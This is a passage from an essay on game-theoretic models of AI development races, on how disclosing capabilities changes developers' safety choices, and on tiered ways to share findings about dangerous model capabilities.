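The announcement may also have changed how carefully other developers worked. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this possibility with a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

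If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows any capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/2. Winning instead of losing is worth s, so this raises its expected payoff by s·d/2. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds d to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by d/2. The loss is larger than the gain whenever s is below 1, so both teams choose full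 safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team knows it will probably lose unless it cuts corners, while a strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, and if it wins, the risk of disaster is 25 percent.

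If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 would score 1.0, and the other team could win by choosing 0.1. The other team would then have a 10 percent chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, because the other team could then match its score only by giving up safety altogether. The leader wins, with a 70 percent risk of disaster. If the second team's capability were 0.4 instead, the leader could choose full safety and still win.

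| What the teams know | Risk with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 | Risk with capabilities of 1.5 and 0.4 | Average risk over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Openness does harm when the leader learns that a rival is close, and it helps when the leader learns that the rival is far behind. In this example it raises the average risk, but it can reduce the risk when enmity is lower. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average risk of 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know both. At these values, most teams that know only their own capability are weak enough to cut corners, but if everyone can see the capabilities, a lead of 0.5 is enough to make the leader completely safe.

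The first row of the table shows that the teams are safest when they don't know even their own strength. This isn't an argument against testing for dangerous capabilities, because the teams in this model can use the knowledge only to decide how fast to race. A real developer that tests its model can also add safeguards or warn the people at risk, as Anthropic did.

### When openness lowers the risk

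In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their model has two states, and if their scores are a and b, the first wins with probability

e^(m·a) / (e^(m·a) + e^(m·b)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.3 in the score, a state wins 65 percent of the time if m is 2 and 95 percent of the time if m is 10. A low m fits early research, when nobody knows which approach will work. A high m fits the final stage, when a little more effort almost guarantees winning.

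When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, so the states take fewer risks. This effect is stronger when capabilities are public. Two states that know they are evenly matched cut safety drastically in a decisive race, but they restore it quickly as luck matters more. A state that does not know its rival's capability changes its behavior more slowly. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. Even in a decisive race, secrecy does not always help much. For the same enmity and range of capabilities but no luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5 percent whether capabilities are public or secret.

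Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was far behind, built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Khrushchev's unsupported boast did not discourage the Americans, but that proof of a large Soviet lead might have. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 did prove a Soviet lead, yet it made the Americans speed up. Under the model, this happened because the gap between the two space programs was small. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases cannot also test it.

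Nobody has measured how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that confident forecasts of fast progress are a sign of high decisiveness, and Anthropic made such a forecast when it predicted that many companies would match Mythos within a year. The prediction also implies that rivals were close behind, which is when openness does the most harm. But if rivals can catch up within a year, losing the lead for a few months may not hurt a developer much, which would mean low enmity and a safer race.

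The risk is higher if a losing team's AI can also cause a disaster, as it can when several companies release similar models. Each team then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and spends less on safety. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of related work, recommends sharing safety knowledge with the leading teams in such cases, but warns against relying too much on any single model of AI races, including its own.

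In a laboratory version of such a race, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that their choices depended on early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, not just on their attitude to risk. This supports the idea that news of a rival's progress can make people less careful. But the groups differed only in how large the risk could become, so the experiment did not test whether participants behaved differently when told more about their rivals.

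Anthropic's conduct shows how hard it is to detect such an effect from outside. On June 2 it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos. A week later it gave the public access to Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Competition may have hurried the release, or Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week.

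### A different harm from Hirshleifer's

In the corn example, early news destroys insurance but doesn't change the harvest. The announcement in the race models makes a disaster more or less likely because the teams change how careful they are in response. The announcement can therefore do harm even if nobody had insurance to lose, and a disaster would also harm everyone outside the race.

Hirshleifer's remedy partly applies to AI races. His landowners do better to insure before the information is revealed, and AI developers could similarly agree to share the winner's profits before they reveal their capabilities. This would lower the enmity between them. In the example with two teams and public capabilities, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average risk from 42 to 23 percent. But insurance that paid developers after a disaster would make the race more dangerous, because they would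 lose less in a disaster.

Neither race model includes defenders who can use a warning to protect themselves. Ding's model does, and it supports warning them in confidence. Project Glasswing shared the flaws in confidence but announced the capability publicly. The capability would have been hard to keep secret once more than 50 organizations were using the AI model, although Anthropic could have told them less about its performance.

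### What developers can share at low cost

A developer can share the parts of a finding about a dangerous capability separately. A threat model describes how someone could cause harm and what each step would require. Neither a threat model nor a threshold for stronger safeguards has to reveal what any particular AI model can do. For example, a developer can explain that an attack requires finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving through a network, without saying how often its unreleased model succeeds at each step.

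Developers and regulators need this kind of sharing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no agreement on the best way to estimate the risks of advanced AI. The EU's code of practice nonetheless asks developers to use state-of-the-art methods. The paper concludes that progress depends partly on independent evaluation and on tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail.

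Developers usually lose little by sharing test methods, too. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explained how Anthropic measures a model's ability to turn flaws into attacks, and two academic benchmarks let others make similar measurements. But a new test can reveal how capable a developer's model is. Carlini and colleagues turned to unknown flaws largely because Mythos Preview had mostly mastered the older tests, and a rival that learns this can tell that the model is far ahead. If an academic group publishes the harder test, nobody can tell which developer needed it.

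The table suggests how a developer might divide up a finding about hacking ability:

| Part of the finding | What rivals learn about the developer's lead | What attackers gain | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and general threat model | Almost nothing | Little | Everyone |
| Test method | Usually little | Some, if it includes effective search tools | Other developers; the public after a review |
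| The model's scores | A lot | Little | Government testers and selected defenders |
| Tools and prompts that bring out the ability | Some | A lot | Vetted security teams |
| Unrepaired flaws | Little | The most | The people who can repair them |

Anthropic already divides some of its disclosures this way. It gives its search tools to qualifying security teams on request, and in October 2026 it introduced three levels of access to its models' security abilities. It also releases the information in its ledger in stages. Each entry first shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity after the maintainer has the report, then names the software and the type of flaw when the waiting period ends. Withdrawn entries stay visible, so Anthropic cannot remove its mistakes unnoticed.

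Developers could use the same method for capability findings. A developer could publish a hash of its test results on the day it got them, give the full results to a government institute, and publish them once rivals' models had caught up. The hash would prove that the developer had not altered the results in the meantime, without revealing the scores to rivals. The institute would have to repeat some of the tests, because the hash could not show whether the results were correct or complete.

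Hashes would also let developers register their own findings with the proposed clearing house for jailbreaks without revealing the flaws to anyone.
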